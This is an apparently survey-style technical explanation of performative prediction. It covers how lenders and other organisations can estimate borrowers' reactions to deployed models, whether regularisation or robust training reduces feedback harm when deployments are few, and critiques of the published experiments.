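To find the model with the lowest performative risk, a bank has to know how borrowers would react to models it has never used, but each deployment reveals the distribution map only for the model deployed. The bank can learn about other models by deploying more of them or by making assumptions about how people react. Methods meant to improve on retraining differ mainly in how they combine these two approaches.

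### Counting the deployments

In the linear model that Cyffers and colleagues study, the required number can be worked out exactly. Let x be a person's features, θ* the weights that best predict the outcome in the original data, and M a *feedback matrix*. After the bank deploys θ, outcomes follow

y = x · θ* + x · Mθ + noise

The entry of M in row i and column j is how much feature i's association with the outcome changes per unit of weight the deployed model puts on feature j. A regression on the new data returns θ* + Mθ. The bank knows θ* from the original data, so it can subtract θ* to get Mθ.

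With p features, M has p² unknown entries, but each deployment gives only the p numbers in Mθ. The bank therefore needs the original data plus p deployments in independent directions, meaning that no deployed model is a weighted sum of the others. With eight features, M has 64 unknown entries and each deployment supplies eight equations, so the bank has to deploy eight models, which takes twelve years at eighteen months per round. A network with a hundred million parameters would need a hundred million deployments.

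One deployment can be enough if each feature's weight affects only that feature's association with the outcome, as Cyffers and colleagues assume, because M then has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. If the deployed model gives a feature a weight of 0.4 and its association rises from 0.30 to 0.38, the feedback coefficient is 0.08/0.4, or 0.2. The deployed model has to give every feature a weight well away from zero, because a feature with no weight causes no reaction to measure.

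The number of deployments needed depends on how much each one reveals, as well as on the number of unknowns. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that shifts every predicted vote margin by the same amount, μ · θ, where μ is an unknown vector. With eight parameters, μ has eight entries, as many as the diagonal matrix. But each deployment reveals only one number, the size of the common shift, so the forecaster still needs eight deployments.

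Deployments can also run in parallel. If applicants react only to the model that scores them, a bank could divide them into eight groups, give each group a different model, and learn the whole matrix in one round. But it would have fewer records per model, and it would have to approve eight models at once, some of them deliberately poor, and justify charging similar applicants different rates. The approach fails when the groups affect one another, as drivers do.

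### Why retraining reveals so little

RRM also deploys one model after another, but it chooses each to fit the latest data, so the models become nearly identical as the sequence converges. In the coin example, where the reaction has strength ε = 0.25, the bank deploys 0, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. Suppose it collects 10,000 records under each model and estimates ε from the change between one dataset and the next. The estimate has a standard error of 0.03 from the first two datasets, 0.12 from the second and third, and 0.48 from the third and fourth, which is almost twice ε itself. To keep the original precision, the bank would need about sixteen times more records in each round than in the one before.

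With several features, the weights also stop changing in new directions. In the linear model, each change of weights under RRM equals the previous change multiplied by M. If two features have feedback coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 and original weights of 1, the first model changes both weights by 1, the second by 0.5 and 0.1, and the third by 0.25 and 0.01. By the third model, nearly all the change is in the first feature's weight. A spurious feature, with no association of its own with the outcome, may never receive any weight, and the bank then learns nothing about what would happen if it did.

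To learn the map, a bank would have to deploy models that it does not believe to be good. In the coin example, if it drew θ at random from the whole permitted range, −0.5 to 0.5, its average loss after deployment would be 0.292, compared with 0.25 for predicting one half for everybody. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, note that people also bear the consequences of such experiments, and regard limits on exploration as crucial in practice.

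### Fitting a model of the reaction

The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues assumes a *location family*, in which deploying θ shifts every record by a fixed matrix times θ. In the first stage, the learner deploys a new random model for each record it collects, and estimates the matrix by least squares. It then deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect an equal number of records without any performative effect. In the second stage, which needs no further deployments, the learner adds each candidate model's estimated shift to these records to simulate the data that candidate would produce, and picks the candidate with the lowest simulated loss.

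The assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. To come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ records for a model with d parameters, if the loss is well behaved and the records have about as many dimensions as the model. Derivative-free methods, which only compare the losses of slightly different deployed models, need about d²/Δ². With 20 parameters, Δ = 0.01 and all constants set to one, the two-stage method needs 2,000 records and derivative-free methods need four million.

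Miller and colleagues tested the method on a regression with 20 parameters and on the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, which has 11. In the credit simulation with a weak reaction, the method needed only a few thousand records, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Half of those few thousand records each came from a new random model, so the learner deployed well over a thousand models. The problem can be solved with far fewer deployments, because eleven well-chosen models and the zero model, with many records from each, would also identify the matrix.

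In the same test, the two-stage method was clearly more accurate than greedy deploy and lazy deploy. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable points perform worse than optima, but the evidence is weak at that setting. The sensitivity was 0.0001 and the weight vector's length was capped at 10, so applicants moved their features by at most 0.001. A shift that small can hardly explain a visible gap in accuracy, and slow optimisation seems the likelier cause. The comparison at a sensitivity of 100 is more persuasive, because the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy while greedy deploy and lazy deploy barely improved after 10,000 records.

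A real bank would not know whether its borrowers form a location family. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, therefore ask what happens when the assumed family is wrong. Their procedure has the same structure: deploy random models, fit the parameters of an assumed distribution map, and minimise the performative risk as if the fitted map were true. They prove that the resulting loss exceeds the optimum by at most

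2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The first error is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk computed from the best-fitting map in the family, and more data cannot reduce it. The second error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

Their illustration is a coin without features, where the model simply predicts a probability θ of heads. The true probability is ½ + μθ + ηθ², but the learner assumes ½ + βθ and fits β. With μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the results are:

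| Model | Predicted probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| Plug-in, β fitted on one deployment at θ = 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.209 |
| Plug-in, β fitted on many random deployments | 0.806 | 0.205 |
| Performative optimum | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The wrong map recovers about two thirds of the possible improvement over the stable point, and over two fifths of it after a single deployment. This could encourage an organisation with few rounds, but the learner needs at least a second deployment to find out whether to trust the map, because a family with one unknown fits any single deployment perfectly, even if the family is wrong.

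The guarantee also loosens quickly. If 95 per cent of people react as assumed, the rest react arbitrarily, and the loss never exceeds 1, the bound allows an excess loss of 0.2 even with unlimited data. Lin and Zrnic's experiments gave better results than this bound. They used 5 and 10 parameters in a location family with an added quadratic term, and 5 in a simulation of people who change their features to raise their score. In both, the method quickly approached the optimum when the assumed map was right and levelled off above the optimum when the map was wrong. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the plug-in model and the true optimum under similar conditions, and this distance also vanishes when the family contains the true map.

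### Estimating the slope instead of the whole map

Performative gradient descent, the method of Izzo and colleagues, learns only how the data respond to small changes in the current model. The learner must know the mathematical form of the data distribution, such as a bell curve with a fixed spread, and be able to estimate its parameters from each dataset, so that it can compare them across past deployments.

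Answering this local question still takes at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, because the distribution may respond differently to each parameter. The largest test had five parameters, the prices of five goods, and the method used 14 deployments for ordinary gradient steps before its first step with the full gradient. Average demand fell by 1.5 units for each unit increase in price. A seller who treats demand as fixed has a reason to raise prices as long as anything sells, so the stable prices, about 4.4, are those at which average demand is zero. Performative gradient descent found the optimal prices, which are half as high, while repeated gradient descent went to the stable ones.

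Each good's demand depended only on its own price, but the method was not given this information and estimated all 25 possible effects. In a second test, on a spam filter with two parameters, Izzo and colleagues specified in advance that ordinary senders would not react and that spammers would react to only one parameter. The method then needed only one initial step, and the loss after deployment ended about 9 per cent lower than under repeated gradient descent.

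The distance between successive models creates a dilemma. If each dataset's estimate can be wrong by δ, the models are a distance s apart and the true relationship has a curvature of at most c, the error in the estimated slope is at most

2δ/s + cs/2

The first term is large when the models are close together, as in the late rounds of RRM, and the second is large when they are far apart, because a straight line between them doesn't follow the curve. At the best distance, the bound is 2√(cδ). Measuring each distribution a hundred times more precisely therefore shrinks the bound only tenfold, and it takes 10,000 times as many records.

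When the estimates contain random errors, the method's overall bound on the squared slope of the performative risk falls only as T to the power −1/6, where T is the number of deployments, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many deployments. The method converged much faster in the experiments. It also relies on the performative risk being bowl-shaped, since otherwise a downhill path can end at a poor model. Miller and colleagues show that, under a further condition on the distribution map, the bowl shape is guaranteed only up to ε = γ/(2β), half the limit for RRM. In the coin example the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

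*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the approach to populations that adapt slowly. The learner must then separate the effect of the new model from people's continuing adjustment to the old one.

### Ruling models out without deploying them

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume much less about how the data respond to the model. Their method needs only two bounds, ε on how fast the data change with the model and L_z on how fast the loss changes with the data. The performative risk may have any number of local maxima and minima.

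The method uses the data from one deployed model to calculate the loss of every other model on that data. If the bank has deployed θ, the performative risk of an untried model θ′ differs from the loss of θ′ on the data from θ by at most L_z · ε · ‖θ − θ′‖. The bank can discard θ′ if its lowest possible risk under this bound is higher than another model's highest possible risk.

In the coin example, L_z is 1. Suppose the bank deploys θ = 0.2 and collects enough data to ignore sampling noise. It can then rule out every model below 0.05, which is more than half of the permitted range. If it next deploys 0.4, only the models between 0.27 and 0.45 remain. The bank has narrowed the search to 18 per cent of the range in two deployments, without using any of the bad models at the lower end.

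Each deployment rules out only models close enough to the deployed one, and with more parameters, the untried models lie in many more directions. In the worst case, halving the permitted error with p parameters requires deploying 2ᵖ times as many models (256 times as many for eight parameters) and collecting four times as many records for each. The number of models can be much smaller if few are nearly optimal. If the data don't depend on the deployed model (ε = 0), one deployment with enough data is sufficient to find a model within the permitted error.

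Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate the method with one parameter and a made-up loss function, and report no larger experiment. They acknowledge two limitations that matter to an organisation with few deployments. The sensitivity is generally unknown, so a bank would first have to use some deployments to estimate it. Their measure of success also gives another week with the same model the same cost as a week with a new one, although a new deployment usually costs more.

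### Assumptions in place of deployments

An organisation that knows the form of the reaction may not have to experiment. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers and Atif, 2024) describes the reaction as a transformation that the deployed model applies to each record. The organisation must know this transformation, but not the distribution of the records. It can then apply each candidate model's transformation to a sample of original records and compare the resulting losses before deploying anything.

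For classifiers and a reaction that is linear in the model's parameters, Cyffers and Atif prove that the performative risk is convex if deploying a more accurate model makes classification harder, however strong the reaction is. Spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a better filter meet this condition, but a self-fulfilling credit score doesn't, because it makes defaults easier to predict. Under this condition, minimising the performative risk is equivalent to training against an adversary that alters the records, which is a well-studied problem. Cyffers and colleagues later cite this work as evidence for ridge regularisation and describe its numerical tests as small-dimensional.

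*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies when such learning is possible in principle. The learner has a sample from the data distribution and knows the type of shift that its classifier will cause. A family of classifiers counts as learnable if some algorithm, given enough records, will almost certainly pick a classifier whose performative risk is close to the lowest in the family. The same family may be learnable under one type of shift but not another.

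A compromise is to assume how people make decisions and estimate only what remains unknown. Lin and Zrnic apply this to a score with a cut-off. They assume that each applicant can raise their score by up to a fixed limit, the same for everyone, and does so only if that is enough to reach the cut-off. These applicants end up exactly at the cut-off. If 8 per cent of applicants now score exactly at the cut-off, and 8 per cent of the original population scored up to three points below it, the limit is three points. The bank can then predict how applicants would react to any other cut-off after a single deployment. If some applicants can raise their score by ten points and others can't raise it at all, the prediction will be wrong, and the bank couldn't detect this from the share of applicants at the cut-off alone.

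In the coin example, a bank that correctly assumes that ε is 0.25 can calculate the optimum, 0.4, from the original data and deploy it at once, for a loss of 0.17. But if people react against the prediction with the same strength, this model has a loss of 0.33, which is worse than predicting one half for everybody. The first model from ordinary retraining would have a loss of 0.23 in that case. The bank would discover its mistake after one round, which for a lender means eighteen months of loans.

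### When the model decides which outcomes are visible

All the methods above assume that a deployment reveals the full distribution it causes, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds this problem to the framework and shows that it can mislead retraining even when nobody reacts to the model.

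In their example, 90 per cent of applicants have a feature value of −1, the other 10 per cent have +1, and everyone would repay. The model has one parameter θ, which cannot be negative, so it can only rate the second group above the first or treat both alike. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only the second group, sees them all repay, and raises θ as far as it can. If the limit is 5, the model wrongly gives the first group a repayment probability of 0.7 per cent. Further rounds do not correct the error, because the lender keeps rejecting the people whose repayments would reveal it.

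Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious version of RRM that uses the observed outcome for accepted applicants and an upper bound on the loss for rejected ones. The bound is based on a range of plausible repayment probabilities, which the lender works out from similar applicants it has accepted at some point, assuming a limit on how quickly the probability can change with the features. If the limit is 0.15 per unit of distance and the nearest accepted applicants, one unit away, repay in 30 per cent of cases, the range is 15 to 45 per cent. If ordinary RRM would converge with all outcomes visible, the cautious version stays within a bounded distance of the stable point.

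The method was tested on simulated loans with 100,000 applicants per round, starting from real credit-score distributions and adding a penalty for unequal treatment of Black and white applicants. It came closer to the stable point than any alternative without access to the missing outcomes. Adding data from earlier deployments, as affine risk minimisers do, gave almost the same result as using only the latest accepted applicants, because the older data was missing those outcomes too.

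The ranges narrowed quickly, but the simulation ran for 400 rounds, which would take the lender 600 years. The method also depends on the limit of 0.15, which a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn from its accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit in one experiment by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A lender could do the same within a single deployment, though it would lose money on some of these loans. Setting the limit 50% too low or too high changed the distance to the stable point but left the average loss after deployment at 0.336.

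### Is repeated risk minimisation neglected?

Cyffers and colleagues say that the methods for estimating the performative effect work only on "relatively toy examples in small dimensions" and that many of them need numerous deployments. The published tests largely support both criticisms.

| Method | Parameters in the tests | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (Miller and colleagues) | 11 and 20 | a new random model for every record in the first half of the data |
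| Performative gradient descent (Izzo and colleagues) | 1 to 5 | up to 14 to start, then one per step |
| Ruling models out (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | 1, as an illustration | two in the illustration; grows exponentially with dimension in the worst case |
| Plug-in (Lin and Zrnic) | 5 and 10 | a new random model for every record |

Izzo and colleagues measure efficiency mainly by the number of deployments, and consider their method practical because many systems receive updates every few days. That is reasonable for a video platform, but it does not help a lender, or anyone whose model has thousands of parameters and an unknown pattern of feedback among them.

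The further claim that existing mitigation methods largely fail to address RRM depends on what counts as mitigation. RRM is probably the most studied procedure in the field, but most of that work, from the original convergence theorem to the cautious version of Valdrighi and colleagues, is about whether the sequence of models approaches a stable point. A guarantee of convergence is of little use to a bank that will deploy only twice.

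Work on the performative optimum addresses the harm more directly but usually abandons RRM, because the learner has to experiment. Valdrighi and colleagues say they aim for stability instead because optimality takes several deployments and exploration, which they think typically requires a simulator of how the world reacts.

Some research falls in between, such as the reuse of older datasets by Khorsandi and colleagues, which helped most in the early rounds. A learner that knows the form of the reaction can correct for it before the first deployment, and one that has to estimate only a single number can correct for it after one deployment. The claim of neglect is therefore too broad, but it holds for the case that Cyffers and colleagues care about most: a model with many parameters, one to three rounds, and no reliable knowledge of how people will react. For that case they propose regularisation,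 which an organisation can apply without estimating the distribution map.

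## Can regularisation reduce the harm when deployments are few?

Regularisation changes only the training loss in RRM, not the schedule. The simplest form, *ridge* regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training favours smaller weights. If people's reactions make a model's weights grow from round to round, this penalty may offset the growth. Kabra and Patel proved in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that plain retraining can be suboptimal even under simple shifts, and that small samples make this worse. They also showed that adding regularisation can correct both problems. Cyffers and colleagues work out how large the penalty should be.

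### A penalty that cancels the feedback

This analysis uses the linear model described earlier, in which each feature has its own feedback coefficient, here between −1 and 1. A positive coefficient means that relying on a feature makes it more predictive. Half of the features are predictive, and the other half are spurious, with an original weight of zero.

Under ridge RRM, each round solves

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of ½ · Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) + ½ · λ‖θ‖²

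where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the organisation has plenty of data and that the features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Every weight then follows its own rule:

new weight = (w + b × deployed weight) / (1 + λ)

A feature's weight settles at w/(1 + λ − b), where w is its weight in the original data, b is its feedback coefficient and λ is the penalty. If every feature has a coefficient of 0.2 and there is no penalty, all weights settle at 1.25 times their original size. A penalty of 0.2 restores the original weights exactly, because λ and b cancel.

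Cyffers and colleagues judge a model by its *excess risk*, which is its loss on the original distribution minus the noise no model could predict. They scale the problem so that a model with all weights at zero has an excess risk of 1 on average. In the example, the penalty lowers the excess risk at the stable point from 0.0625 to zero.

A single penalty only partly cancels the feedback when its strength varies between features. Suppose half of the predictive features have a coefficient of 0 and the other half 0.4, so the average is still 0.2. Without a penalty, the first group keeps its original weights, the second group's weights settle at 1.67 times their original size, and the excess risk is 0.22. With a penalty of 0.2, the weights settle at 0.83 times their original size in the first group and 1.25 times in the second. The excess risk falls to 0.045 but not to zero, because no single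 penalty can cancel the feedback in both groups.

For weak feedback and uncorrelated features, the excess risk is approximately

(average of b²) − 2λ × (average of b) + λ²

The approximate excess risk is lowest when λ equals the average feedback coefficient, where it equals the variance of those coefficients. In the uneven example, the approximation is good near this minimum, where it gives 0.04, but poor at λ = 0, where it gives 0.08 instead of 0.22. The exact best penalty is about 0.3, which leaves an excess risk of 0.033, so the formula is better for choosing a starting value of λ than a final one.

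If people react against the prediction, the average coefficient and the best penalty are both negative. A negative penalty rewards large weights, and many standard tools do not allow one. With such a tool, a traffic service whose forecasts keep drivers at home would do best, on this measure, with no penalty.

When features are correlated, ridge regularisation can make the model rely slightly on a feature that plain RRM would ignore. Suppose a predictive and a spurious feature have a correlation of 0.5, and only the predictive one has feedback, with a coefficient of 0.2. Without a penalty, the weights settle at 1.25 and 0. The general formula lowers the best penalty from 0.2 to 0.15. With that penalty, the weights settle at about 1.01 and 0.08, and the excess risk falls from 0.0625 to about 0.008. The spurious feature gains weight because spreading weight across correlated features reduces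 the sum of squares that ridge penalises.

### Which deployments benefit

The stable point says little about an organisation that will deploy two or three times. In the uniform example, starting from data that no model has touched, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | Weight, no penalty | Excess risk on original data | Weight, penalty 0.2 | Excess risk on original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
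| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.972 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.058 | 0.995 | 0.00002 |
| Stable point | 1.25 | 0.063 | 1 | 0 |

At the first deployment there is no feedback to cancel, so the penalty only makes the model worse. The benefit starts in the second round. Cyffers and colleagues motivate their work partly with organisations that deploy once, but if such an organisation had plentiful training data that no earlier deployment had affected, the penalty would make its model worse with no benefit.

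In this example, the bank can avoid this drawback by training its first model without a penalty and applying λ = 0.2 from the second round on. The weights are then 1 in every round. The theory uses the same penalty throughout and does not cover such a schedule.

A single deployment can also benefit from regularisation if the records already reflect an older model. Many lenders used credit scores long before they built their current models, so even the first model they train can count as a second round. If the previous score gave each feature its original weight, the association in the records is 1.2 times its original size, and one training run with a penalty of 0.2 brings the weight back to 1.

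When feedback is stronger, the penalty helps more within a few rounds. With a coefficient of 0.9 on every feature, plain RRM gives weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 in the first three rounds, eventually converging to 10. Adding a penalty of 0.9 gives 0.53, 0.78 and 0.89. The excess risk is then 0.22 instead of zero at the first deployment, but 0.01 instead of 2.9 by the third. The penalty also speeds up convergence, reducing the distance to the stable point a hundredfold in 7 rounds instead of 44.

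### The best penalty depends on the aim

These results count a model as good if it matches the original distribution. Its current users experience something else. In the uniform example, deploying a weight of θ changes the true association to 1 + 0.2θ. The excess risk on the data that each model brings about is then:

| Round | No penalty | Penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
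| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.041 |
| Stable point | 0 | 0.040 |

By this measure, the penalty makes every deployment worse. The noise in this model has a fixed variance, so moving the data cannot make outcomes easier to predict. The stable point of unpenalised repeated risk minimisation is therefore also the performative optimum.

The penalty also does little to reduce the change in people's behaviour. The association between a feature and the outcome is 1.25 times its original size at the stable point without the penalty, and 1.2 times with it. Regularisation removes the effect of feedback from the model's weights, but people still react to the model. If the harm is that a high score makes borrowers more likely to default, four fifths of that harm remains under the penalty.

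The answer is different again for the biased coin, because the variance of the outcome there depends on the model. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, ridge RRM settles at μ/(1 + λ − ε). A penalty of 0.25 restores the original association of 0.2. With no penalty, the model settles at 0.267, the stable point of plain RRM. To reach the performative optimum of 0.4, the bank would need a penalty of −0.25. An organisation therefore has to decide which data it wants to predict well before it can choose the sign or size of the penalty.

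Cyffers and colleagues choose the original distribution partly because it does not reward a model for making people more predictable. They acknowledge that this choice can mean ignoring real changes in society.

### More features than records

So far the organisation could learn each round's association exactly. But when there are more features than records, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and many of them predict badly. A penalty then helps even without feedback, because it stops the model from fitting noise.

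Cyffers and colleagues study this case by letting the numbers of features and records grow together at a fixed ratio. Each round draws new records, so the weights keep varying, but the excess risk becomes almost predictable. They derive a formula for this risk that holds when the feedback is weak.

When feedback is weak, two rounds are roughly enough to reach that value. The starting model influences the second round only through the first, so its effect is multiplied by the feedback coefficient twice. With a coefficient of 0.1, at most 1 per cent of the effect remains, but with 0.9, up to 81 per cent could remain. This supports their remark that RRM needs only a few iterations, but only for weak feedback.

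The results on the original data reverse the earlier ones. Suppose there are twice as many features as records, the features are uncorrelated, and the variance of the noise is 0.49, about half that of the predictable part of the outcome. With the best ridge penalty, the excess risk is 0.705 without feedback and falls to 0.699 if the predictive features have an average coefficient of 0.1.

Reinforcing feedback helps here because the model initially underestimates the associations. At the best penalty, its weights average 30 per cent of their original size. When deployment strengthens the associations in the data, retraining produces larger weights, which bring the model closer to the original relationship. But the gain is small, and it becomes a loss if people react against the prediction.

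On induced data, the same feedback raises the lowest excess risk. Cyffers and colleagues measure excess risk on new records from the training distribution, which the previous model induced. In the example, it rises from 0.705 to about 0.74. It would be about 0.72 on the data that the new model itself induces. The associations have grown, so a model that already underestimated them now underestimates them by more.

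Noise also determines whether feedback raises or lowers the best penalty. In the example, where the noise variance is 0.49, an average coefficient of 0.1 slightly lowers the best penalty for the original data. If the noise variance were 0.04, the same feedback would raise the best penalty from 0.04 to about 0.05. The direction changes at a noise variance of about 0.32 when there are twice as many features as records, and at about 0.5 when features vastly outnumber records. This is probably because noisy data already require a heavy penalty, and reinforcing feedback makes the signal easier to distinguish from the noise. But on the induced data, reinforcing feedback raises the best penalty at any noise level if there are at least twice as many features as records.

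Feedback on spurious features has the opposite effect on the best penalty for the original data, again when there are at least twice as many features as records. But this effect is proportional to the square of the correlation between spurious and predictive features. At a correlation of 0.3, it is only 9 per cent as large as at a correlation of 1, and it is barely visible in the simulations.

### Housing, law school and credit data

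Cyffers and colleagues then tested the theory on real datasets with artificial feedback. They split each dataset at random into five parts, trained on four in turn and kept the fifth for testing. After each training run, they shifted the outcomes in the next part according to the linear model, with average feedback coefficients from 0 to 0.2. They repeated this for 100 values of the penalty.

The first dataset has 20,640 records and eight features for predicting house prices. The feedback applied to three features: median income, average number of bedrooms and average occupancy. The second dataset covers 20,427 law students and has 22 features. Its original task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, but the researchers predicted students' grades instead, to obtain a numerical outcome.

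| Data | Records per round | Best ridge penalty as feedback grew | Lowest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4,000 | rose | rose |
| Law school | 4,000 | rose | rose |
| Law school | 100 | fell | fell |

The first two rows match the theory for plentiful data, even though both datasets have feature correlations that the theory does not assume. The third row matches the theory for noisy data with more features than records, but the theorem does not cover this experiment because its 100 records are more than four times the number of features. The researchers found no visible effect of feedback on spurious features.

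The experiments were repeated with three other kinds of regularisation. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen inputs during training, the *lasso* penalises the absolute size of the weights, and the *elastic net* combines the lasso and ridge penalties. With 4,000 records the results were broadly similar, though dropout helped on the housing data only when the feedback was strong. With 100 records, stronger feedback raised the best dropout rate and left the best lasso penalty almost unchanged, whereas it had lowered the best ridge penalty. The rule for scaling the penalty may therefore not carry over from one method to another when data are scarce.

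The choice of law school features shows how artificial the feedback is. The researchers selected about half of them at random, including indicators of race, whether the student passed the bar, and a column called "Unnamed0", which is probably a row number. It is hard to see why deploying a model would change the association between a row number and a student's grades.

The last experiment used a neural network and the lending simulation of Mofakhami and colleagues, in which rejected applicants return with features copied from other people. The network had 32 hidden units, the largest size in the original study. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the performative shift was strong. Penalising the squared weights reduced this drop, and the best penalty increased with the parameter δ, which Cyffers and colleagues treat as the strength of the shift.

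That interpretation is questionable. In the original simulation, δ is the part of the rejection probability that does not depend on the model. When δ is higher, more applicants return with scrambled features, but the model has less influence on which applicants those are. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore associate a higher δ with a *weaker* performative effect. If δ has the same meaning in both studies, the experiment mainly shows that a model needs more regularisation when more of its features are scrambled, which would be true even if the scrambling did not depend on the model.

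### Choosing the penalty without knowing the feedback

No available dataset contains a real performative shift, as Cyffers and colleagues note, and this limits what these experiments can establish. The housing and law school tests show that the formulas still work with realistic features and a relationship that is probably not linear. But the tests can't establish whether people react as the linear model assumes, because the researchers used that model to generate the reactions.

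The theory also leaves out changes in the features, such as when applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score. Cyffers and colleagues point out that if everyone's features shift by the same amount, subtracting the new average removes the shift. They also cite numerical evidence from *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, by Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues, that ridge regularisation still helps when only one class of people adapts. Neither point applies to a lender whose applicants adapt only if they are close to the cut-off.

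A bank that accepts the linear model must still choose λ. Organisations usually do this by *validation*, which means training with several penalties and keeping the penalty whose model predicts best on records held out from training. If the held-out records come from the latest deployment, validation will not find the penalty that cancels the feedback. In the uniform example with plenty of data, the model without a penalty fits the current distribution exactly, so validation selects λ = 0 in every round.

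The experiments avoid this difficulty by comparing the penalties on test data unaffected by feedback. A bank could do the same if it had kept enough records from before its first deployment, but it could then train on those records and recover the original weights without any penalty. Regularisation is useful when the original records are too few or too old to train on, or when the bank has to retrain for other reasons, such as a change in the economy. If conditions have changed, the old records are also less reliable for choosing the penalty.

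The alternative is to guess the strength of the feedback. For uncorrelated features, the bank needs only one number, the average coefficient, whereas the methods that estimate the distribution map need at least one for every feature. The guess can also be fairly inaccurate. Suppose the bank chooses a penalty of 0.2 and the features all have the same coefficient. At the stable point, the excess risk on the original data is:

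| True feedback coefficient | No penalty | Penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.063 |

The penalty helps as long as the true coefficient is above about 0.09, so the bank can overestimate the feedback by a factor of two and still gain. Underestimating the feedback does less harm than ignoring it. The serious mistake is to apply the penalty when people react against the prediction, because it then adds to the distortion. A bank that knows only the direction of the feedback could therefore reasonably choose a small positive penalty when the feedback is reinforcing and no penalty otherwise.

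A bank that has already retrained once can estimate the coefficient instead of guessing it. If the weights grew by 20 per cent between the first and second training runs, and nothing else changed, the coefficient is 0.2. But the bank can also use this comparison to estimate each feature's own coefficient, provided the feature's weight was not close to zero, and could then correct the weights one by one. A common penalty is therefore attractive mainly when the individual estimates are too noisy to use. Hardt gives a different reason for using a penalty, which is that it can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

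### Training for the worst case

*Distributionally robust* training prepares a model for data that differ from its sample by minimising the worst loss over all distributions within some distance of the observed one. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with RRM, and *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) extended it.

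Each round of their method has three steps. The organisation collects records under the current model. For each record z, it searches for an altered record z′ that makes

ℓ(z′; θ) − a‖z′ − z‖²

as large as possible. The first term is the current model's loss on the altered record, and the second charges a price for the alteration. The organisation then trains on the altered records and deploys the result. A low price a allows large alterations and produces a more cautious model, while a very high price brings back ordinary RRM.

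This is closely related to ridge regularisation. If the loss were linear in the features, with the model's weights as slopes, the worst alteration would add exactly ‖θ‖²/(4a) to the loss of every record. This is a ridge penalty whose size depends on a, which sets how strongly alterations are discouraged. For the logistic loss used in credit scoring, the penalty is approximately the same, but scaled down for records that the model already predicts well.

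Robustness makes the convergence condition stricter. In the simplest case, with a constant price and a loss that does not curve upwards as the record changes, the guaranteed factor per round is

εβ/γ + β²/(2aγ)

compared with εβ/γ for plain RRM. The second term appears because the altered records depend on the current model even when people do not react to it. If β and γ are both 1 and the first term is 0.5, a price of 30 raises the factor only to 0.52. A price of 1 raises it to 1, and the guarantee disappears.

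Wang and colleagues tested the method on the credit-scoring simulation, in which applicants change three features in proportion to the model's weights. The models converged within 20 rounds at all four sensitivities tested, from 1 to 100, and within three rounds at the two lowest.

They also compared accuracy before and after applicants reacted. Accuracy before the reaction fell as the sensitivity rose, which they attribute to the safety margin of the robust models. After the reaction, the robust models were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones at every sensitivity tested except zero, where they were less accurate. As with the ridge penalty, the organisation gives up some accuracy on current data for a later benefit. But here the benefit is on the data that the model itself brings about, where the ridge penalty in the linear example did harm.

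The robust model's accuracy after deployment even improved as applicants reacted more strongly. Wang and colleagues explain that the model reshapes the data in a way that makes the two classes easier to separate. That would help the lender, but Cyffers and colleagues test on the original distribution, which avoids rewarding this kind of change.

It is unclear how much of the improvement requires robust training. The simulated lender's loss already included a ridge penalty, and the comparison varied the price of alterations but did not test a heavier ridge penalty. The training data were also deliberately perturbed, which gives robust methods an advantage unrelated to applicants' reactions. That advantage was evidently too small for them to beat ordinary training at zero sensitivity.

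The parameter *a* is hard to choose for the same reason as the ridge penalty: the right value depends on how far people will move the data. In this simulation the choice did not matter much, because the robust models did better than ordinary training at every value tested, and slightly better at lower values. A bank with different applicants would still have to guess which value to use.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, apply the worst-case idea to the distribution map instead. An organisation starts from an assumed map and looks for the model with the lowest worst-case performative risk, given that the true map may differ from the assumed one. This protects against a wrong assumption about how people react, which is the main weakness of the plug-in method. The organisation still needs an initial map, and a bank whose model uses many features may have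 little to base one on after only one or two deployments.

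## Can retraining find the right signal when the model's influence is strong?

The convergence theorem for RRM applies only when the model's influence on the data is weak. Hardt allows the influence to be arbitrarily strong but assumes instead that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video platform, this part could be a video's quality, which affects how long people watch regardless of where the platform displays the video.

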